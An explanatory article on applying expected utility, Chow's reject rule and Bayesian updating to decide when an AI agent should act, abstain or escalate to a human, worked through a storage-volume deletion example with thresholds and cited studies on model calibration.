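# Using expected utility to decide whether an AI agent should act, abstain or escalate

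## What the decision layer decides, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages and making purchases. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and an agent rarely knows everything that bears on them. A decision layer is a component that reviews each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and decides whether to carry it out, drop it, or pass the case to someone better placed to judge. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a standard method, which is to estimate how likely each outcome is, assign a number to how good or bad it would be, and choose the option with the best probability-weighted average.

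Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that a company rents from a cloud provider. The volume is probably unused, and p is the probability that it is. Deleting an unused volume is worth +10, because the company stops paying for it. Deleting one that a service still relies on is worth −490. Leaving the volume alone is worth 0, and asking its owner subtracts 2. This example is invented, but many real requests also offer a likely, modest gain and carry a small risk of a very large loss.

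The *state* is the relevant fact that the layer cannot choose, here whether the volume is unused or in use. The *evidence* is whatever bears on the state, such as the date of the last write, the label on the volume, or the agent's own report that nothing seems to depend on it. The *prior* is the probability of each state before the layer takes the evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards, here p for "unused" and 1 − p for "in use". *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and *loss* is utility with its sign reversed, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility.

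The *permitted actions* are the options that the operator's rules do not forbid. The layer can act, which means carrying out the deletion without asking anyone. It can abstain, which means changing nothing and saying so. Or it can escalate, which means handing the decision to a reviewer (a person or a stronger model) whose ruling is final. The reviewer here is the volume's owner.

The *posterior expected utility* of an action a is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the posterior:

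EU(a) = Σ P(s | evidence) × u(a, s), summed over the states s

where u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a when the state is s. The *Bayes action* is the permitted action with the highest value. With p = 0.95, and an owner who always knows the answer and always rules correctly, the three options come out as follows.

| Action | If unused (0.95) | If in use (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
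| Delete | +10 | −490 | 9.5 − 24.5 = −15 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | 10 − 2 = +8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 7.6 − 0.1 = 7.5 |

Asking the owner is the Bayes action. Deleting has the lowest expected utility even though the volume is very probably unused, because a one-in-twenty chance of losing 490 subtracts 24.5 on average, while the likely gain adds only 9.5. If the owner has left the company and nobody else can decide, escalation is no longer a permitted action and abstaining becomes the Bayes action.

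The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Doubling every payoff in the table and then adding 100 to each leaves the ranking of the three options unchanged. Replacing −490 with −20 keeps the outcomes in the same order from best to worst, but it raises the expected utility of deletion to 8.5, which is higher than that of asking.

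The formula also assumes that the action does not influence the state. That holds here, because whether a service relies on the volume does not depend on whether the agent deletes it. When the assumption fails, philosophers disagree about how to compute expected utility. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the state, and causal decision theory does not. The two agree whenever acts and states are independent and each act has a definite outcome in each state. Deleting a volume that is in use may not have a single definite outcome, because the volume may have a backup, which makes the deletion far less damaging. A designer can split "in use" into two states, or use −490 as the average over both.

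### Abstaining, escalating, refusing and asking

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) lists clarification questions, abstention and escalation among the decisions a system of agents has to make, but does not define them separately. A working decision layer needs separate definitions because the options lead to different losses and leave different parties to handle the case.

An abstention closes the case. The engineer learns that the layer did not delete the volume, and the storage charges continue. An agent that hits an error and gives up without telling anyone also changes nothing, but it has not abstained in this sense, because nobody knows that the volume is still there. An escalation keeps the case open. The volume may still be deleted, but someone else has to spend time on the decision and authorize it.

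Refusing a malicious request is different from abstaining, although the agent doesn't carry out the request in either case. Suppose the engineer wants the volume deleted because it holds evidence of fraud. Better evidence that no service uses the volume could change an abstention into a deletion, but it would not make this request acceptable, because the objection is to its purpose. Refusal therefore belongs in the rules that set which actions are permitted, which apply before any expected utility is calculated. If the purpose is uncertain, a designer can include it in the states, assign it a probability, and use the ordinary calculation.

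Asking the user a question ("Did you mean the volume in the test account?") gives the layer evidence but leaves the decision with it. The layer updates its posterior on the answer and compares the options again. If the informant is never wrong and asking carries the same penalty as escalating, the two have the same expected utility, because the layer would delete on a yes and abstain on a no. They can differ when the answer may be wrong. If a hesitant "I think so" raises p only to 0.97, deletion still has an expected utility of −5 and the layer will not go ahead. Had the layer escalated instead, a reviewer who was equally unsure could have ruled for deletion, and that ruling would have been final.

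### Calibration

Every figure in the table depends on p, so it matters whether p is calibrated. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a layer is calibrated, about 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 90% turn out true. Suppose a layer assigns p = 0.999 to a batch of volumes of which only 95% are in fact unused. It correctly computes an expected utility of 9.5 for each deletion from that p, deletes the volumes without asking, and loses an average of 15 per volume. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If 95% of the volumes considered for deletion are unused, a layer that assigns 0.95 to every one is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between them. It would ask the owner about every volume, even those that a quick check of the logs would have shown were almost certainly unused.

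### Why expected utility is the standard rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, calls the theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to given ends. The most influential argument for it starts from preferences and derives the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classic version in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. It concerns lotteries, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

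- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ordering, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

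Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Continuity lets us interpret a figure like −490 as meaning that the company would be indifferent between leaving the volume alone and a gamble with a 98% chance of a harmless deletion and a 2% chance of a destructive one.

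The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with what they started with but less money. Continuity seems wrong to some people when the worst outcome is death, since no gain of $10 seems worth any chance of dying. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

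Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a version with a hundred tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. The switch violates independence because only the part common to both options has changed, and no utility function fits both choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is wrong. Managers who assign utilities to outcomes by gut feeling for a decision layer may therefore give answers that no single set of utilities can reproduce.

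Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a decision layer isn't given the probability that a volume is unused. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory addresses this problem by replacing lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, is related to the independence axiom. It says that states in which two acts have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. If preferences satisfy his six axioms, they follow expected utility, and they determine a unique probability function as well as a utility function. The theory requires a very large set of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for any given outcome, the set must include an act that produces it in every state, so one act must yield bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human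 race.

Both theorems derive numbers from coherent preferences. The designer of a decision layer does the reverse, writing down probabilities and utilities and computing the choice from them. This makes the layer's choices consistent with one another, but no axiom helps establish whether 0.95 and −490 are the right figures.

A different argument for using expected utility relies on repetition. By the laws of large numbers, the average result over many independent cases of the same kind is very likely to be close to the expected utility. A policy of deleting every volume at p = 0.95 would turn out well nineteen times in twenty and still lose about 15 per volume on average. Critics object that people choose a career or a spouse only once or a few times, but this is less of a concern for an agent that tidies storage all day. The assumption of independence is a weaker point, because if a thousand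 estimates rely on one faulty inventory, their errors are correlated and averaging gives little protection.

Abraham Wald, a statistician, reached Bayesian rules without any axioms about preference. He studied decision rules, which are plans that set in advance what to do for each possible piece of evidence. He judged a rule by its risk, which is its expected loss in each state, including any loss from gathering evidence. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Wald called a rule *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

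Suppose the agent cannot ask, and an activity log shows recent traffic on 90% of volumes in use and on 20% of unused ones. Deleting when the log is quiet is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if the volume is unused and 0.1 × (−490) = −49 if it is in use. The reverse rule, deleting when the log shows traffic, is worth 2 and −441. It is worse in both states, so we can discard it without knowing how common unused volumes are. Never deleting (0 and 0) and always deleting (10 and −490) are not dominated, so the choice among the three remaining rules depends on the prior. Deleting on a quiet log is best when the prior probability of "unused" is between about 0.86 and 0.995. Never deleting is best below that range, and always deleting is best above it. Each of the three is therefore the Bayes rule for some prior.

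Wald proved that this holds beyond the example. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under what he called weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule has a risk no higher in every state. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the general theory, which includes the complete class theorem. Among rules with bounded risk, and under a list of technical assumptions, every rule that is neither a Bayes rule nor a limit of Bayes rules in his sense is dominated by a rule that is one or the other. With one further assumption, the theorem holds for Bayes rules alone, without the limits.

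The theorem is easy to overstate because it allows any prior. Even the rule of always deleting passes the test, since a sufficiently confident prior supports it. Wald wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, let alone that the experimenter knows it, and he discussed Bayes rules mainly because he used them in his proofs. Expected utility also faces standing objections as a complete account of rational preference, based on unbounded values, goods that are difficult or impossible to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

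### The language model as a source of evidence

Although the agent's language model already works with probabilities, Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reasoning belongs in the layer that controls it. This layer treats language models and tools as black boxes whose outputs are fallible evidence. It maintains a posterior over the few unknowns that matter to the task and chooses by expected utility. Their control layer also chooses which model or tool to consult and when to stop consulting, but the same principle applies directly to deciding whether to act.

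Their main reason is that a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, rather than to the answer to the question being decided. It might spread them over "unused", "idle" and "orphaned" when all three mean that the volume can be deleted, and so look uncertain even though its outputs agree. It might also put nearly all its probability on "yes" when the logs it has read don't settle the question. Making the model itself Bayesian, with a posterior over its billions of parameters, also still takes too much computation to be practical, and Papamarkou and colleagues cite tests in which the predictions of pretrained models violated conditions that Bayesian updating implies.

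One of their examples is close to the storage case. A production system has failed, and the possible causes are a memory leak, a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) and a change in an outside service. Separate agents read the logs, review recent code changes and summarise the operational context. The controller treats each agent's message as a noisy observation about the cause and revises its posterior. It then queries another agent, runs a diagnostic tool or, if the uncertainty stays high, escalates to a human operator.

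Papamarkou and colleagues limit their claim to situations where the system is uncertain about something that matters and one kind of error is much worse than another, as with the storage volume. They accept that a system can make decisions without explicit probabilities, as many reinforcement-learning methods do, and that prompting alone works well on short tasks with low stakes. They support their position with arguments and design sketches, not experiments. Under their proposal, the agent would treat the model's statement "this volume appears to be unused" as evidence. How far that evidence should move p depends on how often the same model outputs the same statement about volumes that turn out to be in use.

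## Pricing the outcomes and deriving the thresholds

The payoffs determine how high p must be before the layer should delete the volume without asking, regardless of how the layer arrives at p. A designer can therefore calculate the thresholds before the agent handles any cases, using a table of each action's utility in each state.

### Filling the table

The first step is to remove the actions that the operator's rules forbid. Leaving a forbidden action in the table with an enormous loss attached doesn't forbid it. Suppose wiping an audit log has a utility of −1,000,000 if somebody needs the log and +10 if nobody does. The calculation favours wiping it whenever the probability that somebody needs it is below about one in 100,000. An operator can also rule out any action whose probability of harm exceeds a set cap, whatever the payoffs are.

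The designer next chooses the states, which are the columns of the table. A distinction needs its own column if it could change the best choice, and two states can share a column if every action has the same utility in both. The month in which someone created the volume doesn't affect any utility, so it may be evidence but it isn't a state. Whether a volume in use has a backup does affect the utilities. Suppose half of the volumes in use have a tested backup, and deleting one of these loses only 40 units of utility (for the time it takes to restore), while deleting one without a backup loses 940. The average loss is 490, and the designer can use that figure as long as the layer cannot tell the two kinds apart. If the layer can look up whether a backup exists, the average is wrong for every volume in use, and the designer should split the column.

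Each entry should then cover everything that follows from taking that action in that state, including delay. The 2 for asking the owner stands for a few minutes of the owner's time and a short wait. Waiting does little harm when the volume is just idle. But if another service is about to run out of disk space and the deletion would free some, an hour's wait may do far more harm than taking up the owner's time, and 2 is too low.

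Reversibility lowers the loss from a mistake, and it can also add another action to the table. The agent might detach the volume, wait a week and delete it only if nobody complains. Suppose this is worth 9 if the volume is unused (the company pays for one more week) and −30 if it is in use (a service fails until someone reattaches the volume). The expected utility is 39p − 30, which is better than asking when p is above about 0.966 and better than immediate deletion when p is below about 0.998. At p = 0.98, detaching is worth 8.2, asking 7.8 and deleting 0, so a designer who assigns utilities only to the action that the agent proposed would miss the best one.

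Abstaining also needs a value. In the storage case it is 0 by convention, because the table already counts the continuing charges as the 10 saved by deleting an unused volume. Entering −10 for abstaining as well as +10 for deleting would count the same money twice. Any other consequence of abstaining needs its own figure. If the company has to delete unused volumes by Friday or pay a penalty of 30, abstaining is worth −30 when the volume is unused.

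### Eliciting a utility

Some of these figures come from invoices. The loss from deleting a volume in use usually has to be estimated, since it may include lost data and angry customers. The owner of the risk, meaning whoever answers for the loss if it happens, should make that estimate. This may be a manager rather than the volume's owner.

The continuity axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests a way to turn that judgement into a number. The designer asks the manager: "If you could not ask anyone, at what probability that the volume is unused would you be indifferent between deleting it and leaving it alone?" If the answer is q, the two options have the same expected utility at that point, so

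10q + u(1 − q) = 0, which gives u = −10q / (1 − q)

An answer of 0.95 gives −190, 0.98 gives −490, and 0.99 gives −990. Few people have a firm sense of the difference between 98% and 99%, yet it roughly doubles the loss, so it is better to ask for a count, such as "How many harmless deletions would make up for one destructive one?" A loss of 490 corresponds to an answer of 49.

The designer can check the first answer by asking the manager how rare mistaken deletions would have to be before the agent should stop asking the volume's owner. If asking counts as a loss of 2 and a mistaken deletion as a loss of 490, the consistent answer is one deletion in 245. If the manager says one in 50, the implied loss from a mistaken deletion is only 100, so either one of the answers or the value given to asking is wrong. Given the Allais example, the designer should expect some conflicts like this and take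 them back to the manager, who may revise one of the answers after seeing what it implies.

Often the manager cannot give a single figure for the loss, because it depends on which service turns out to rely on the volume. Suppose the loss has a 90% chance of being 100 and a 10% chance of being 4,000. The designer can enter the average, 490, because the expected utility of deletion depends only on the average loss. Using the most likely figure, 100, would understate the loss by a factor of almost five. Averaging the thresholds instead of the utilities is nearly as bad. If asking carries a loss of 2, the threshold for deletion is 0.98 when the loss from a wrong deletion is 100, and 0.9995 when it is 4,000. The weighted average of these thresholds is about 0.982, which is the right threshold for a loss of only 111.

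The average has to reflect the evidence in the particular case. If busy volumes are both more likely to be in use and more damaging to lose, recent traffic should lower p and raise the estimated loss. If two managers answer 0.95 and 0.99, a designer can average the resulting values of −190 and −990 to get −590, because both managers compared the same saving with leaving the volume alone and so used the same zero and unit. But this treats a disagreement about priorities as uncertainty about a fact, and it would be better for someone with the authority to settle the disagreement to do so.

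### Acting or escalating

The simplest layer has two options, to act on its best judgement or to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model this choice for agents built on language models. A correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w, and escalation costs c_l, the labour of the person who decides instead. They assume that c_w is larger than c_l, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask. If p is the probability that the agent is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and escalating costs c_l for certain. The layer should act when

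(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, that is, when p > 1 − c_l/c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold gives a calibrated agent a lower expected cost than any other. They treat the reviewer's judgement as the correct answer, so escalation never leads to an error in their model.

They also prove that expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the probabilities. Even a small bias matters a great deal when errors have serious consequences. With c_w = 490 and c_l = 2, the threshold is 0.996, so the layer accepts an error probability of up to about 0.41%. If the layer overestimates every probability by half a percentage point, it will in effect accept up to about 0.91%, more than twice as much.

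C. K. Chow published this rule in work on pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, for classifiers that may decline to give a label. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for a classifier with a loss of 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and c for rejecting the case. The best policy is to give the most probable label if its probability exceeds 1 − c and to reject the case otherwise. If losses are measured in units of c_w, c equals c_l/c_w and the two rules are the same.

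A correct answer may also carry a loss, such as the computing time the action uses. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, subtract this loss from the loss for rejecting and from the loss for an error, then divide the first difference by the second. The classifier should reject when the probability of error exceeds this ratio. A loss that applies equally to correct answers, errors and rejections cancels out.

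Errors can also differ in severity. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states Chow's rule for any loss function, under which the system rejects when the expected loss of the prediction reaches the loss from rejecting. The rule can therefore be applied to volumes with and without a backup. At p = 0.97, deleting a volume known to have a backup has an expected loss of 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 for asking, so the layer should delete it. For a volume known to have no backup, the expected loss is 0.03 × 940 = 28.2, so the layer should ask. The threshold for p is 0.95 with a backup and about 0.998 without one.

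The layer can follow the rule without an exact value for p. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both exceed 0.8. They use this to train classifiers that learn only which side of a threshold a case falls on, without estimating probabilities. But this training builds the threshold into the classifier. If the operator later revises the loss from 490 to 980, a layer that stores a probability needs only a new threshold, while one that stores only whether p exceeds 0.996 needs a new classifier.

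### Unequal errors and the three-way rule

Chow's rule in its simplest form assigns the same cost to both kinds of error, but wrongly deleting a volume costs far more than wrongly leaving it alone. Cost-sensitive classification accounts for this difference when there is no option to reject. In the version that Charoenphakdee and colleagues use, the two error costs add up to 1, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the probability of that class exceeds the cost of a false positive. In the storage case, wrongly deleting a volume costs 490 and wrongly leaving an unused one alone forgoes 10. The first is 98% of the total, so if the layer can't escalate, it should delete above p = 0.98 and abstain below it.

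Once the layer can also ask an owner who is always right, there are three expected utilities to compare:

- Delete: 10p − 490(1 − p) = 500p − 490
- Abstain: 0
- Ask the owner: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

Asking is better than abstaining when 10p − 2 > 0, so above p = 0.20. Deleting is better than asking when 500p − 490 > 10p − 2, which simplifies to 490p > 488, so above p ≈ 0.996. This gives the three-way rule:

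| Probability that the volume is unused | Best action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Abstain | At 0.10: abstain 0, ask −1, delete −440 |
| 0.20 to about 0.996 | Escalate | At 0.95: ask 7.5, abstain 0, delete −15 |
| Above about 0.996 | Act | At 0.999: delete 9.5, ask 7.99, abstain 0 |

The two-way rule gives the upper threshold when c_w = 490 and c_l = 2. These values come from subtracting the best utility available in each state from every entry for that state in the payoff table. This lowers the expected utility of every action by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. If the volume is unused, deleting it now loses 0 and leaving it alone loses 10. If it is in use, deleting it loses 490 and leaving it alone loses 0. Asking loses 2 in both states, so the layer is a classifier with a reject option, with a loss of 490 for wrongly deleting the volume and 10 for wrongly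 leaving it alone. The upper threshold is 1 − 2/490, and the lower one is 2/10.

If the designer priced both errors at 490, the layer would ask about every volume with p between 0.004 and 0.996. At p = 0.10, asking is wasteful because it costs 2, while leaving the volume alone has an expected cost of 0.10 × 10 = 1. Owners would receive many questions about volumes that are very probably in use. A layer that can only act or escalate would send them the same questions, because it has no other way to leave a volume alone.

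For other cases, let g be what the company loses if the layer abstains rather than acts when the action is right, L the loss if the action is wrong, and c the cost of asking. The layer should abstain when the probability that the action is right is below c/g, escalate when it is between c/g and 1 − c/L, and act when it is higher. A penalty for inaction raises g. For an unused volume, the Friday deadline raises g from 10 to 40, so the lower threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the upper one doesn't change.

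The escalation band vanishes when the lower threshold meets the upper one, which happens when

c ≥ g × L / (g + L)

For the storage case this is 4,900/500 = 9.8. If asking costs exactly 9.8, both thresholds are 0.98, and if it costs more, the layer chooses only between deleting and abstaining. This could happen at night, when asking means waking an engineer. With equal error costs, asking stops being worthwhile at half the cost of an error, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. That is why Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c is below 0.5. With three or more possible labels, the most probable one may have a probability well below a half, so asking can still be worthwhile at more than half the cost of an error. These figures assume that the owner is never wrong, and escalation is less attractive if the owner can make mistakes.

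Guan and colleagues object that the costs of errors are usually unknown in practice. They instead limit the share of each class that the classifier may reject, then search for the two thresholds that best separate the classes within those limits. They compared this with an earlier method that minimises cost subject to a single limit on all rejections. On one data set, with 335 positive and 3,842 negative cases, the earlier method, with a 30% limit and equal error costs, rejected 73% of the positive cases and 27% of the negative ones. Their method, with a 30% limit for each class, rejected 28% and 29%.

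Separate limits are useful when the number of reviewers is fixed, but they still imply relative costs for the outcomes. If a team tells its agent to delete whenever p exceeds 0.99 and to ask otherwise, it has implicitly set the cost of a destructive deletion at 100 times the cost of asking, since c_l/c_w = 0.01. The team should not use this threshold if it would reject that ratio.

### Confidence targets in question answering

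Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They propose applying the same expected-utility arithmetic to test scores by giving each question a *confidence target*, t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0.

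Answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second of these as 2.) A target of t = 0 brings back the usual scoring, under which guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues note that several large examinations have penalised wrong answers in this way, including the American SAT in earlier years and India's JEE.

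Abstaining on the volume corresponds to saying "I don't know". Dividing the payoffs by 10 gives +1 for a correct deletion, 0 for abstaining and −49 for a destructive deletion. A penalty of 49 corresponds to a confidence target of 0.98, since 0.98/0.02 = 49. The layer uses the same threshold when it cannot escalate.

Other scoring schemes also imply a single threshold. If a correct answer earns r, abstaining earns a and a wrong answer loses w, answering has the higher expected score when p exceeds (a + w) / (r + w). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.8. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.7. If "I don't know" earned 0, the threshold would be 0.5.

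In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that a penalty for errors is equivalent to a reward of t for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two schemes differ only in the scale's zero point and unit. They prefer the reward version because it is easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

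Their experiment suggests that telling a model the threshold does not ensure that the model follows it. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025, and stated targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more often as the target rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero overall, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models were overconfident, so a decision layer should make the comparison with the threshold itself, using a probability that someone has checked against outcomes. Models also differ widely in what they do when nobody states a price.

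The penalty for an error can also change which of two designs scores higher. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions included no scoring instructions, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. But when a point was subtracted for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

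### How the thresholds move with the payoffs

The −490 is a judgement, so the designer should find out how much depends on it. Halving and doubling the loss gives:

| Loss if the volume is in use | Start asking at | Delete without asking above | Delete above, with nobody to ask | Asking is never worthwhile at a price of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 | 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 9.6 or more |
| 490 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 9.8 or more |
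| 980 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 9.9 or more |

Doubling the loss barely moves the upper threshold, but it halves the risk that the layer accepts. The layer deletes without asking if the chance of a mistake is below about one in 123 when the loss is 245, one in 245 when it is 490, and one in 490 when it is 980. The lower threshold depends on the gain, and doubling the gain to 20 halves the threshold to 0.10. The loss doesn't affect it, because neither abstaining nor asking a perfectly reliable owner ever destroys a volume in use. Doubling the price of asking moves the lower threshold to 0.40 and the upper one to 0.992.

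At p = 0.95 the layer asks the owner under all three losses, so the choice between them doesn't matter for such a volume. At p = 0.997 it does, because the layer deletes if the loss is 490 and asks if it is 980. Even then, a moderate error in the loss does little harm. If the true loss is 980 and the layer uses 490, it wrongly deletes volumes with p between 0.996 and 0.998 without asking, which costs at most 2 per volume on average. If the true loss is 4,900, using 490 can cost up to 18 per volume. Setting the loss too high is safer, because the worst result is an unnecessary question, which costs at most 2. A designer who is unsure of the order of magnitude should therefore choose the larger figure if the owner is available and has time to answer. When there is nobody to ask, overstating the loss makes the layer keep unused volumes and can forgo almost the whole saving of 10 on each.

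### Why one threshold for all actions is a mistake

An agent that tidies storage may also rename files and restart servers. A team might want a single rule for all of these, such as "ask if less than 95% sure". With invented error costs, and asking still priced at 2, the two-way rule gives very different thresholds:

| Action | Cost of an error | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a draft document | 4 | 0.50 |
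| Restart a test server | 20 | 0.90 |
| Delete a volume with a tested backup | 40 | 0.95 |
| Delete a volume that may have no backup | 490 | 0.996 |
| Delete a customer database | 20,000 | 0.9999 |

A threshold of 0.95 is right for only one of these actions. An agent that is 90% sure about renaming a draft would ask first, accepting a loss of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4. An agent that is 96% sure nobody needs the customer database would delete it without asking, with an expected loss of 800. Raising the threshold for every action to 0.9999 protects the database but sends nearly every rename and restart to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that an agent that always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to take over.

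Kalai and colleagues accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" in tests of language models, provided that the instructions state them. They consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. That is reasonable for a test, which aims to grade every model by the same known rule. In deployment, however, the operator is trying to limit the harm itself. In an example from their 2026 article, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift.

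The operator can sort the agent's actions into a few classes by the size and reversibility of the damage they could cause, rather than study every command separately. The owner of each risk can then set a price for the class, and the layer can compute the threshold from that price and the current cost of asking. The class should depend on the target as well as the command, since the commands to delete a volume in a test account and in production may differ by a single word.

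## Turning model outputs and tool results into a probability

Tools don't report the probability p directly, so the layer has to combine evidence such as a log, an inventory entry and a paragraph of text from the agent into a single estimate of p before comparing it with a threshold. The usual procedure is to choose the state, set a prior from past cases, estimate how often each signal appears in each state, and update by Bayes' rule.

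### From past cases to a posterior

The state should be the fact that determines the payoffs, such as "the volume is unused". "The deletion command will run without an error" is unsuitable because the command also runs without an error on a volume in use. Many published measurements of agents' confidence concern whether the agent will complete its task, so a designer who uses them should check that completing the task rules out the harm in question.

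If the engineer's request could refer to two different volumes, the state must also include which one the engineer meant. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but look something up or defer to someone else when it lacks knowledge. A single confidence score does not show which of the two problems the agent has.

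The prior is a base rate. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 earlier requests to delete a volume, and the owners later confirmed that 900 of the volumes were unused and 100 were in use. The prior probability that a volume is unused is then 0.90. The records must have reliable outcomes and cover the same kind of case, in this example volumes that engineers asked an agent to delete, rather than all the volumes the company rents. If the company counts every deletion without a complaint as harmless, the prior will be too high, because a job that runs once a quarter may not fail until months later. For a new system with no such records, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest starting from expert defaults or a small set of labelled tasks.

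The same records provide the *observation model*, which gives the probability of each signal in each state. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its probability if the volume is unused divided by its probability if the volume is in use. These invented counts use the same error rates for the activity log as the earlier example:

| Signal | Among 900 unused | Among 100 in use | Likelihood ratio | p after this signal alone |
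|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log is quiet | 720 | 10 | 8 | 0.986 |
| Log shows traffic | 180 | 90 | 0.22 | 0.667 |
| Agent reports that nothing depends on the volume | 855 | 60 | 1.58 | 0.934 |
| Agent gives a less definite answer | 45 | 40 | 0.125 | 0.529 |

The agent's assurance is weak evidence because the agent also gives it for 60% of the volumes that are in use. Its hesitation is much stronger evidence.

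Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). The odds after a signal are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses this form for an agent that decides partway through a task whether to hand it to a stronger model. In the storage case, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and a quiet log raises them to 72 to 1, a probability of 0.986. In natural logarithms, the quiet log adds 2.08 to the prior log-odds of 2.20, giving 4.28. This matches the records, in which 720 of the 730 volumes with a quiet log were unused. Deleting without asking requires odds of 244 to 1, or log-odds of 5.50, so the quiet log provides a little under two-thirds of the required increase in log-odds. The layer asks the owner because asking has an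 expected utility of 7.86, compared with 3.15 for deletion.

Reading the log does not change p on average. The log is quiet in 73% of cases, which gives p = 0.986, and shows traffic in the other 27%, which gives p = 0.667. The weighted average is 0.90, the same as before the reading. Shaikh proves that this holds for any correctly updated belief. This provides a simple test. If an agent's confidence drifts up or down on average as it works through a set of tasks, its confidence is wrong at some stage.

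Likelihood ratios are often less certain than they look, because the harmful state is rare. The 10% rate of quiet logs among volumes in use is based on only ten quiet logs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5.5% and 17.5%. The posterior would then be between 0.976 and 0.992, and the layer would ask the owner anywhere in that range. A signal that never appeared among the volumes in use is more dangerous, because its estimated likelihood ratio is infinite and would override all other evidence. Yet a signal absent from a sample of 30 volumes in use could still occur in nearly 10% of all such volumes. Designers usually add a small number to every count to keep the ratio finite.

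### What the available signals measure

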